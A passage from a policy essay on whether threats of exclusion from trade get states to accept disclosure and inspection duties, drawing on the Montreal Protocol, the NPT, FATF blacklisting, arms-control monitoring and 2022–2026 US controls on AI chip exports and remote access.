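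However, the dates alone cannot separate the effect of losing trade from the effect of receiving money, because the import ban began in January 1990 and the parties agreed to create the fund at the London meeting that June. Few developing countries apart from Mexico had joined before that meeting, and many joined soon after it. The break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia also added new countries to the count.

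South Korea provides better evidence for the trade ban. Its factories supplied 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. It expected switching away from them to cost much more than the fund would pay. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and a ban on goods made with CFCs would have threatened its sales to the United States and Europe. It joined in 1992, a year before the parties decided that such a ban was unworkable. The OECD also lists public concern about ozone, access to new technology and the ten-year delay as reasons to join, but fear for its exports is the most convincing explanation of why Korea gave up a growing industry.

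Statistical work gives the tipping argument less support. *Why Cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) tested whether governments' decisions to ratify depended on one another. It rejected free riding as a motive for not ratifying and found little evidence that a country's largest trading partners influenced its decision. Most governments seem to have decided independently.

This is a serious problem for the claim that states joined because their trading partners had. But a country's largest trading partners are not necessarily the ones that sell it CFCs or buy its refrigerators. Also, if all governments believed in 1990 that nearly everyone would soon join, each might have ratified at about the same time to protect its trade, without waiting for a particular partner. The evidence from Beron and colleagues therefore weakens the case for step-by-step tipping more than the case that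 the trade threat mattered.

Ratification dates are more informative than a record of which governments ratified. *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* (Wagner, 2016) models a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join, while the net benefit of membership grows over time. One government's decision can then bring another's forward (tipping) or delay it (free riding). Wagner estimates the direction and strength of this influence from the dates and uses simulations to explore its possible causes. These causes are hard to separate because each new party shrank the outsiders' market for CFCs, enlarged the market for substitutes, and added to the diplomatic pressure on those still outside.

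*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* compares 647 environmental agreements and finds that those restricting economic activity later attract more amendments and accessions. It suggests this is because companies in outside countries press their governments to join. Another possible explanation is that negotiators include trade restrictions mainly in treaties they already expect to grow.

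### Money, substitutes and the large producers

The fund probably explains India's and China's decisions better than the trade ban does. Suppose that one state in the ten-state example has such a large home market that trade with each partner is worth only 0.2 to it. Even if the other nine have joined, membership secures trade worth 1.8 but otherwise brings a net loss of 4, so the state stays out unless the others pay it more than 2.2. India and China were in roughly this position. The OECD concludes that the fund led them to join and that the trade restrictions then made joining the best choice for practically everyone else. This order is plausible, although Korea's case suggests that the threat to trade was already influencing some exporters.

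The founding members needed less persuasion to join. Sunstein (2007) notes that action against ozone depletion was worthwhile for some countries, including the United States, even if they acted alone. In the example, such a state would gain more than 5 from its own cuts. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, find that the cuts of the late 1980s fit a model in which each country pursued only its own interest. National income and two measures of governments' preferences explain most of the variation in cuts. The trade ban was therefore probably not the main reason the first rich countries joined, but their membership made the ban effective against others.

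Substitutes were also cheaper and quicker to develop than industry had expected. Texas Instruments saved more than $300,000 a year by redesigning its production so that its circuit boards needed less cleaning. But in 1993 the main new refrigerant cost three to five times as much as CFCs had in 1986. The treaty probably encouraged some of the research, since companies knew that CFCs would become scarce, so cheap substitutes are partly a result of the agreement as well as a cause of its success. Dugoua describes her work as the first quantitative study of whether the protocol prompted this innovation.

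Large producers had a commercial reason to accept the phase-out. DuPont, the main American producer, announced in October 1986, almost a year before the treaty, that it could sell substitutes within about five years if it had the right incentives. A worldwide ban on CFCs would create demand for those substitutes and stop competitors from undercutting them by selling CFCs. *critical review of the successful CFC phase-out versus the delayed methyl bromide* calls the treaty a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers.

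Its comparison case is methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide used on strawberries and tomatoes. The treaty also covers methyl bromide, and Article 4 bans trade in it with outsiders. The experts advising the parties saw no significant technical or economic obstacle to stricter controls. Yet in 1997 the parties gave developed countries until 2005 to stop using it and allowed exemptions for "critical uses", which American strawberry growers relied on for years afterwards. Growers had less to gain from giving up methyl bromide than DuPont had from giving up CFCs. The trade ban could penalize countries for staying outside the treaty, but it didn't get members to agree to strict limits on one another.

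## Whether exclusion explains why states accepted the duties

The regimes described so far differ in what they ask of members and in what outsiders lose.

| Regime | Entry condition | What members disclose | Who checks | What outsiders lose | Main states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom (1950–94) | Acceptance by the members | Planned sales to communist countries | Other members, before the sale | Easier American licences, unless they copied the controls | Neutral countries such as Sweden |
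| Wassenaar Arrangement | Consensus; effective export controls | Refused sales and some approved ones | Nobody | A veto and shared warnings | China, Israel |
| MTCR | Consensus; for some, giving up missiles | Refused sales | Nobody | A veto and protection from some American sanctions | China, Israel |
| NPT | Renouncing nuclear weapons, except for five states | All nuclear material | IAEA | Most reactors and fuel, through the suppliers' rules | India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea |
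| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Consensus; following the guidelines | Refused sales | Nobody | A veto over the rules | India, Pakistan |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Ratification | Weapons, listed chemicals and plants | OPCW | Trade in the more dangerous chemicals | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan |
| Australia Group | Consensus; belonging to both weapons conventions | Refused sales | Nobody | A veto and shared warnings | China, Russia |
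| Biological Weapons Convention | Ratification | An annual return, often not sent | Nobody | No trade | Egypt, Israel |
| Montreal Protocol | Ratification | National production and trade totals | The parties, from reports | Trade in the chemicals and some products | None since 2009 |

The supplier groups are the hardest to join, and their members disclose the least. The heavier disclosure duties are in treaties that any state can join, and states that stay out of most of these treaties lose some trade. States outside the Biological Weapons Convention lose no trade, and it has the weakest disclosure duties of the four treaties.

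This pattern fits the idea that states accept disclosure to avoid exclusion. But nine regimes are too few to prove it, and negotiators who wanted a strict treaty may have asked for both inspections and a trade ban. Israel appears in five rows of the last column, and most of the other states there also have a serious military rival. This suggests that lost trade matters less to a state that feels threatened.

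Rivals have also accepted intrusive inspections when neither threatened the other with exclusion from trade. Wasil and colleagues describe START I, which limited the nuclear arsenals of the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. At certain sites, inspectors from the other side could stay around the clock and search every vehicle big enough to carry a banned item. Each government let inspectors in because it wanted to send its own. Russia halted inspections under a successor treaty, New START, in August 2022, and the United States revoked the Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023.

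### Agreements that ask for little

A treaty can have many members and a good record of compliance simply because it requires little of them. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) compares this to school orchestras that have cut their rehearsals by 75 per cent and still play few wrong notes, which may be because they have switched to easier music.

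Downs and colleagues call an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their model, two countries agree to reduce their tariffs from 100 per cent. A larger reduction benefits both, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. Deeper agreements therefore need longer punishments, during which both countries return to high tariffs. A 5 per cent reduction holds if the punishment lasts two periods. Even if the punishment lasts forever, the largest reduction that holds is about 37 per cent.

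States may therefore accept light duties even if outsiders lose nothing, and the supplier groups' reporting duties are probably this light. Heavy duties need a strong threat against members that cheat as well as states that never join. A ban on trade with non-parties is not enough by itself, because a state can join, cheat and keep trading.

Downs and colleagues find that most American arms agreements before the late 1980s were shallow. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let each side increase its number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues also class the Montreal Protocol as shallow, because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification. This fits the founders' early cuts, but not South Korea's decision to give up a growing industry.

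When states signed a demanding agreement without effective penalties, they often broke it. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s allowed converted aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American ones displaced nearly 36,000. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about.

The agreements made around the end of the Cold War are harder to fit into this account. One eliminated a class of missiles in Europe, and START I cut the warheads it covered by about 40 per cent, although neither relied on strong penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so comparing the cuts with its earlier plans makes them look deeper than they were. They may be right, but one could explain away almost any deep agreement by supposing that the state no longer wanted the weapon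 it gave up.

### Comparing the NPT's members with similar outsiders

The same doubt makes the NPT's effect hard to judge. As CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains, some countries never wanted nuclear weapons and gave up nothing by joining. Others did want them, but joined because of pressure from allies, the offer of nuclear technology or fear of becoming outcasts. In others, one government joined and a later one may have regretted it. Iran could be an example, since the shah's government ratified the treaty in 1970, nine years before the revolution. A government that wants a bomb will pretend that it doesn't, so researchers cannot easily tell these countries apart.

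Six of thirteen statistical studies of the question found that the treaty is associated with less proliferation. The other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

CSIS considers a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu the most advanced. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify in a given year and compared members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. The non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and the members had a 1.14 per cent chance. If those risks stayed constant, about half the non-members would pursue a bomb within ten years, compared with about 11 per cent of the members.

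The comparison adjusts only for measurable differences. According to CSIS, a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the result, but a leader's private wish for a bomb could be large enough.

Regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons provide direct evidence of this kind of sorting. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied all 109 states eligible to join one. States with military conflicts or nuclear-related resources were less likely to ratify. But states that expected a conflict with a nuclear power were more likely to ratify, perhaps for their own security, since nuclear powers can promise not to use nuclear weapons against treaty members.

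Even if Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate is right, it measures what happened after states joined the NPT and does not explain why they joined. Access to technology is only one of the three pressures CSIS lists for reluctant members. The inspections may also have restrained them more than the prospect of losing access did. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, and reports the argument that information about other states' behaviour makes cheating riskier.

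### Sanctions that deter before anyone imposes them

Studies of imposed sanctions can miss states that gave in to the threat alone. Suppose ten governments consider building nuclear weapons. Eight depend heavily on American trade and protection, so they drop the idea when Washington threatens sanctions. The other two have little to lose and continue even after the sanctions are imposed. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions will count two failures and no successes, although the threat stopped eight governments.

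Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that after new American laws made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, states that depended on the United States became less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes. He also finds that sanctions rarely stopped a programme already under way. His evidence is a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000, a data set of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. According to a Brown University profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards.

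In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller finds that a threat can sometimes stop a nuclear programme that has already begun, if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Taiwan, for example, relied on American arms and nuclear fuel, and gave up its work on separating plutonium under American pressure.

Most contributors to *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) find the case for the effect of sanctions in Miller's later book on the subject convincing. But Julia Macdonald points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began restricting supplies at about the same time. The fall in new programmes could therefore reflect the threat of punishment, the difficulty of buying the equipment, or both. American sanctions also threatened military and economic aid, so their success does not show that losing access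 to nuclear technology would have been enough on its own.

Deterrence also requires that a state can avoid the penalty by complying, because a threat gives a government no reason to hold back if it expects punishment either way. Miller worries about this in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). Iraq dismantled its banned weapons programmes after the 1991 war, but crippling sanctions remained. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow its leader. In 2018, the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran despite evidence that Iran was complying with its nuclear deal.

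### Two superpowers with the same interest

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2015 that the United States and the Soviet Union enforced the nuclear regime together, whereas most accounts of American pressure treat the Soviet Union as a bystander. As Coe summarises the argument in his review of Miller's book, if Washington let its allies have nuclear weapons, Moscow would let its own allies have them too. Neither side would gain much advantage and both would lose influence over their allies, so they were better off stopping everyone.

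President Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help with nuclear weapons. Miller gives more weight to China's first test in 1964, which made American officials fear that one new nuclear state would lead to another. Coe replies that American policy had begun to tighten in 1961, after France's first test. He also asks why the United States could not have made exceptions for a few friends, since it stopped most other countries even after six had acquired the bomb. He answers that the Soviet Union would have made exceptions too.

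The disagreement affects how much of states' acceptance exclusion can explain. If Coe and Vaynman are right, denial worked because a country refused by one superpower could not turn to the other. Even the largest supplier would have had much less leverage alone. Later events partly support this view. China kept selling reactors to Pakistan when others would not, and in September 2026 Russia and China voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council.

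### The financial blacklist

The best measurements of exclusion's effects come from banking. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering, terrorist financing, and now the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Teams of officials from other countries assess how well a government meets the standards, and the results are published.

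The FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on its "grey list", which means they have agreed to fix the problems under closer monitoring. It puts the worst cases on its blacklist and asks governments to apply extra checks or stronger measures against them. A country leaves the grey list after it completes its plan and assessors confirm this on a visit. The FATF can list any country, including non-members, so the lists resemble a condition of supply more than a trade ban against outsiders.

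In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse compares listed countries with others over time and finds that listing makes a country more likely to criminalise terrorist financing in line with the FATF's standard. She attributes this largely to banks and investors, who treat a listing as a warning and may restrict business with the country even if no government tells them to.

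*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021), estimates that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP after a country joined the grey list. Separate estimates show falls of 3.0 per cent of GDP in foreign direct investment, 2.9 per cent in portfolio investment and 3.6 per cent in other inflows, such as bank loans. The paper covers 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and uses machine learning to choose which other influences on investment to control for.

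These losses are large enough to worry finance ministers, but listing may not have caused all of them. The FATF does not list countries at random, and a country with weak financial laws may also have political troubles that deter investors. The control variables reduce this problem but do not remove it. Morse also measures only whether governments adopted laws. As with the chemical treaty, a government can pass a law quickly and enforce it badly.

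The threat of exclusion can also lead an existing member to comply. In October 2012 the FATF warned Turkey that it would suspend its membership unless it passed an adequate law on terrorist financing by 22 February 2013. Turkey passed one that February. Supplier groups could hardly make such a threat, because the member concerned could veto it.

Banks lose unusually little business when they carry out financial exclusion. A bank that avoids a listed country can lend elsewhere, while a reactor manufacturer may lose one of only a few possible customers. The FATF's record is therefore probably close to the best that a technology-control regime could expect from exclusion.

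### When disclosure is dangerous

Opening a military site can put a country at risk of attack, which changing a banking law rarely does. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this risk the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that a rival could use the information against it, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

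Suppose inspectors need to see 60 of a country's 100 military sites before its rival will trust it, but the country's generals believe the rival could plan a crippling attack after seeing 50. No agreement is possible, even if both countries would prefer one. Now suppose the inspectors can do their work with sensitive equipment covered up, so the generals will tolerate visits to up to 70 sites. An agreement to inspect between 60 and 70 sites would then satisfy both sides.

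In the first section's example, joining was worth 70 to the state and staying out was worth 40. If inspections also create a security risk that the state counts as a loss of 35, membership is worth only 35 and the state stays out. The regime could still bring it in by making exclusion harsh enough to reduce the value of staying out below 35. But a state that fears for its survival may rate the risk so high that no loss of trade would persuade it to join.

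Coe and Vaynman examine Iraq after the 1991 war, the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers during the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military build-up over two centuries. In Iraq, UN inspectors wanted to investigate the security services that hid weapons documents and also protected Saddam Hussein. American intelligence used the inspections to spy on those services. Iran's refusal to open its bombed nuclear sites in 2026 raises the same problem, and both governments also had something to hide.

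*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a related limit for two countries that agree to pause AI development. Cooperation is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out cooperation from the start. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so any danger from exposed secrets would be an additional drawback.

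How much inspectors need to see depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe rate technologies on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and on how deeply they are built into armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors can learn what they need from a distance or a short visit if the uses look different, but they need to see much more if the uses look alike. When the technology is also in use throughout the economy and the military, that access exposes many companies and units that have nothing to do with a violation. Vaynman and Volpe find that agreements are least likely when a technology's uses are hard to tell apart and it is also deeply built into both sectors.

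Large ballistic missiles are easy to recognise and few organisations own them, so two governments can count each other's. Microbes and fermentation tanks are much harder to classify, which would help explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, independently of its lack of a ban on trade with non-members. A ban would have punished non-members without making inspections any safer.

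### When access backfires

Exclusion implies that members will receive something outsiders cannot have. If members receive the technology itself, it may help them build what the regime is meant to prevent. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, looked for this effect in the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which gives countries training and equipment for peaceful nuclear work. They found that states receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

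However, a government already interested in a bomb would ask for that kind of help. Brown and Kaplow control for other reasons to seek nuclear weapons, but governments hide their intentions, which is also a problem for the studies of the NPT. India's 1974 test shows that assistance can add to a country's ability to build weapons, but whether it also creates the desire to build them is much less certain.

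Miller gives a different reply in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). A nuclear power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but it also attracts attention, so other governments are more likely to discover secret military work. A country whose electricity depends on imported fuel and parts also has more to lose from sanctions. In his 2011 work on Yugoslavia, Jacques Hymans argues that cooperation can also weaken a weapons programme by giving its best scientists a chance to leave.

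These arguments are compatible if the kind of help matters. A supplier that sells a power reactor and its fuel keeps the buyer dependent because it can later stop deliveries, but it loses that leverage if it teaches the buyer to enrich its own uranium. The nuclear suppliers' stricter rules on enrichment and reprocessing therefore make sense even if ordinary nuclear aid is fairly safe.

### Where exclusion appears to work

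Exclusion is most likely to work when the members control most of what the outsider needs and all of them refuse to supply it. The early parties to the Montreal Protocol and the two superpowers came close to meeting these conditions, while China's sales to Pakistan show how a single willing supplier can defeat exclusion. Members are also more likely to keep refusing trade if they lose little by it, which helps to explain why banks take the FATF's lists seriously.

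Timing also matters, because a threat works best on a state that has much to lose and has not yet invested in an alternative. South Korea was still expanding its electronics exports when the Montreal Protocol threatened them, and Miller's dependent states mostly gave way before they had invested much in a bomb. India, by contrast, had already tested a nuclear device when most suppliers cut it off.

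The state also has to believe that accepting the duties will end its exclusion. A country can earn removal from the FATF's grey list, and Colombia kept its trade under the Montreal Protocol by submitting its figures before it had joined. An applicant to a supplier group has no assurance that accepting the duties will get it admitted, so the prospect of membership is a weak reason to disclose more.

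The threat of exclusion works better for getting states to disclose laws, licences and national totals than for getting them to accept inspections of sites they consider vital to their defence. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have been subject to the chemical trade ban since 2000 and still have not joined. Further trade restrictions would mostly punish them for a choice they have already shown they can sustain. To bring in states like these, a regime would probably have to make disclosure less dangerous or offer some protection against their rivals.

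## AI chip exports and Pax Silica: access on American conditions

The United States has almost enough control over the supply of AI chips to exclude other countries on its own. Data centres use these advanced processors to train and run AI systems. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and American export law covers many chips made abroad. Since 2022 Washington has set its own terms for access, with help from a few allies but without a treaty or a new supplier group. The latest terms require companies to disclose who uses their chips, but only to the American government.

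### Controls on China, with Dutch and Japanese help

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses American dual-use exports, announced the first controls on 7 October 2022, restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives their aim as limiting exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance.

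Most of these chips come from factories in Taiwan. The United States controls their export through its "foreign direct product" rules, which apply American export law to a foreign-made product if the maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses them, so a Taiwanese manufacturer may need an American licence to send a chip to China.

Washington had less control over chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML and several Japanese firms make machines that American companies could not replace, and China could have kept buying from them. In early 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to tighten their own controls, and both did so later that year. That October the United States added more equipment to its list. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes this as an apparent attempt to match the Dutch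 and Japanese controls. The three governments could settle this among themselves without going through the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia could have vetoed the same controls.

The October 2023 update also closed two gaps. The first limits depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia had designed chips for China that connected more slowly but were still powerful. BIS replaced this test with one based on performance density. It extended the licence requirement to 43 countries because chips were reaching China through third countries.

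### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published a rule that required a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three tiers. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), one aim of the rule was to ensure access for countries and companies willing to accept safety and security measures.

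| Tier | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 18 favoured partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Exempt from the licence requirement |
| Most other countries | Licences normally approved, up to a cap for each country |
| China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo | Licences normally refused |

The cap for a middle-tier country was equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips over three years. A government could double it by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls and technology security with American ones. Small orders did not count towards the cap. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), each buyer could receive chips with a combined processing score of up to 26.9 million a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s.

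Companies that wanted to build large data centres could apply for approval as a "validated end user". One type covered specified locations. The other was open to companies from the United States and certain allied countries. It covered most of the world but limited where a company could put its chips. For example, a company with 100,000 controlled chips had to keep at least 75,000 in the United States and those allied countries, and could put no more than 7,000 in any one other country.

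Approved operators also had to meet security standards, report to BIS and let American officials review their sites. In other cases, licensing officials would weigh the destination, the amount of computing power and the security requirements the buyer had accepted, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025).

Washington chose the favoured countries itself, and a good record in the older regimes did not guarantee a place. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the list. Poland was in the middle tier, although it belongs to all four supplier groups.

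Companies were supposed to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, so there is no evidence of how many buyers would have accepted inspections and reporting to get more chips.

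### Renting what China could not buy

From October 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It was unclear whether this covered a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and rented their computing power to a Chinese company, but many companies assumed it did not. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) observes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of AI chips.

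Some leading Chinese developers came to depend on this arrangement. Ryan Fedasiuk of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation cites a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. His interview appears in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026, though the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to Chinese-owned companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and 21 other countries under American arms embargoes.

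A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is

989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

The number of H100s needed to reach the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758.

News reports usually round this to 750. Just 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips are enough to exceed the threshold. The rule applies well below the scale of leading AI developers, who train on tens of thousands of chips or more. Garcia Herrero (2026) judges in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that it covers almost any AI data centre.

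Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting work between networked sites. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 500 H100s (about 7.9 million units) to Chinese companies, and a linked site in Thailand rents them another 300 (about 4.7 million). Each site is below the threshold, but their combined total of almost 12.7 million exceeds it, so the supplier needs a licence.

The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre later starts renting that much computing power to Chinese companies, its operator needs a licence, even if another company imported the chips. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS will decide case by case, and The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the factors it will consider remain unclear. Computing power is exempt if customers use it only to recommend products or content, as online shops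 and social media companies do, but it must still be reported to BIS.

### Disclosure through the supply chain

The rule makes suppliers responsible for collecting information from foreign data centres. Before shipping chips, a supplier must obtain details of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China or the other listed countries owns or controls them, and be able to give this information to BIS. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt or get a licence before it can safely sell.

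A data centre that wants American chips therefore has to reveal commercial secrets about its customers. Unlike in the nuclear regime, a private seller does the first check. The seller wants to make the sale and has to rely largely on what the data centre tells it. BIS can punish a careless seller, which gives the seller a reason to be thorough, but this is still a weaker check than an independent inspection.

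The second part of the rule concerns countries. BIS added five that it considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

| Destination | Licence for advanced chips | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Required, with case-by-case review | Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent, if the supplier reports monthly |
| United Arab Emirates | Required, with a presumption of approval | No licence if all the recipients are on a pre-approved list |
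| Countries without destination controls, such as Japan and Germany | Not required because of the destination | None needed |

The data-centre rule applies everywhere outside the United States, even to operators from favoured countries. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule has no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad.

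According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the monthly reports for the five countries cover the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and its processing performance, the quantity and the date. This is far more detail than the totals that Wassenaar members send one another, but the reports go only to the US government.

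When BIS reviews a licence for one of the five countries, it will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates with American enforcement. A government can thus improve its companies' chances by helping American officials, though this does not guarantee a particular result.

BIS also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It may restrict imports from them, require more licences, lower their standing in the American export-control system or blacklist the companies involved. BIS has promised only to consider these measures, so it has even more discretion not to impose them than presidents had under the Battle Act.

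### What Singapore and Malaysia have offered

On 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to facilitate American checks on companies in the country. The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* also reports that he said Singapore tracks the chips used there and knows "exactly how they are deployed". He promised firm action against companies that used Singapore to get round other countries' controls, although Singapore does not enforce those controls.

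This looks like disclosure in return for access, and Singapore has said openly that it wants "trusted access" to American technology. But it was cooperating before the rule. CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties to bypass US* reports that in February 2025 a minister said Singapore's customs service was working closely with American officials. In June 2025 BIS inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The suspicions have not been publicly proved. The rule may have prompted a more public offer, but American pressure and Singapore's concern for its reputation as a trading centre had already produced much of the cooperation.

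Singapore's figures also show why a control regime needs more than sales records. Nvidia attributed about 22 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, but the Singaporean government says only about 1 per cent of the chips were used there. Companies often have purchases billed to an office in Singapore and shipped elsewhere. An American official who relied only on invoices would greatly overestimate the number of chips in the country and not learn where the rest had gone.

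Malaysia's trade minister announced a broader duty that would require data centres to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power use helps check the chip figures, since a site that reports 1,000 chips but draws enough electricity for 10,000 may be under-reporting. Eurasia Review's *The Nvidia Affair* reports that Malaysia is considering legislation to monitor data centres and their use of these chips.

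The minister made his announcement the week before BIS released the rule, so the rule cannot have caused it directly. Malaysia may have expected new American restrictions, especially after a scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed broke on 8 November. It had also begun requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025. The government has its own reasons to ask how much electricity data centres use, because they use a lot. After the rule came out, the minister told operators to comply with it, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

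Malaysia has a lot at stake because it has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021. Its operators need American chips, but Chinese companies are the region's main customers for rented computing power. Operators that name their customers may lose some of them, but refusing may leave them unable to buy more chips. For now the threat seems to be encouraging disclosure, although neither government has accepted a permanent duty to the United States.

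The disclosure is also one-sided. Eurasia Review reports that Singapore received limited help from American authorities in its own investigation into server and chip sales. Members of a supplier group can at least expect warnings from other members in return for their own.

### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a partnership to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The first countries to sign its declaration included Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India signed in January and February 2026. The San Francisco Declaration followed on 15 November 2026, a day before BIS released its chip rule, and established five working groups.

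Pax Silica's founding declaration expresses its signatories' support for trusted suppliers and for protecting sensitive technology, but it sets no formal test for entry and requires no regular reports or inspections. Working groups could exchange information on chip smuggling or agree on common rules. But unless governments also accept a duty to report, each can decide what to share, as members of the supplier groups largely do.

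Signing the Pax Silica declaration does not guarantee access to chips either. Singapore was among the first signatories, yet less than a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named it as a diversion risk. The United Arab Emirates got better terms. BIS eased its controls on the country in July 2026, as the bureau's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* records, and the November rule kept the favourable treatment. But the Emirates had made a separate AI agreement with Washington in May 2025, so its membership of Pax Silica may have had little to do with the better terms.

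Israel, another early signatory, has a different problem. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the November rule because of where they are headquartered. Foreign factories now need an American licence to ship advanced chips designed by these companies, unless BIS has individually approved the designer.

These three cases suggest that Washington decides on access country by country and company by company, separately from Pax Silica. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads the partnership, promised on 1 December that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access to American technology. He praised Singapore's cooperation and said he wanted it to set the standard for trusted data centres, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. Pax Silica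 has so far relied on goodwill, but it could offer a definite benefit in exchange for disclosure if Washington turned that standard into a published test and exempted countries that passed from the licence requirement.

### Fast to impose, easy to reverse

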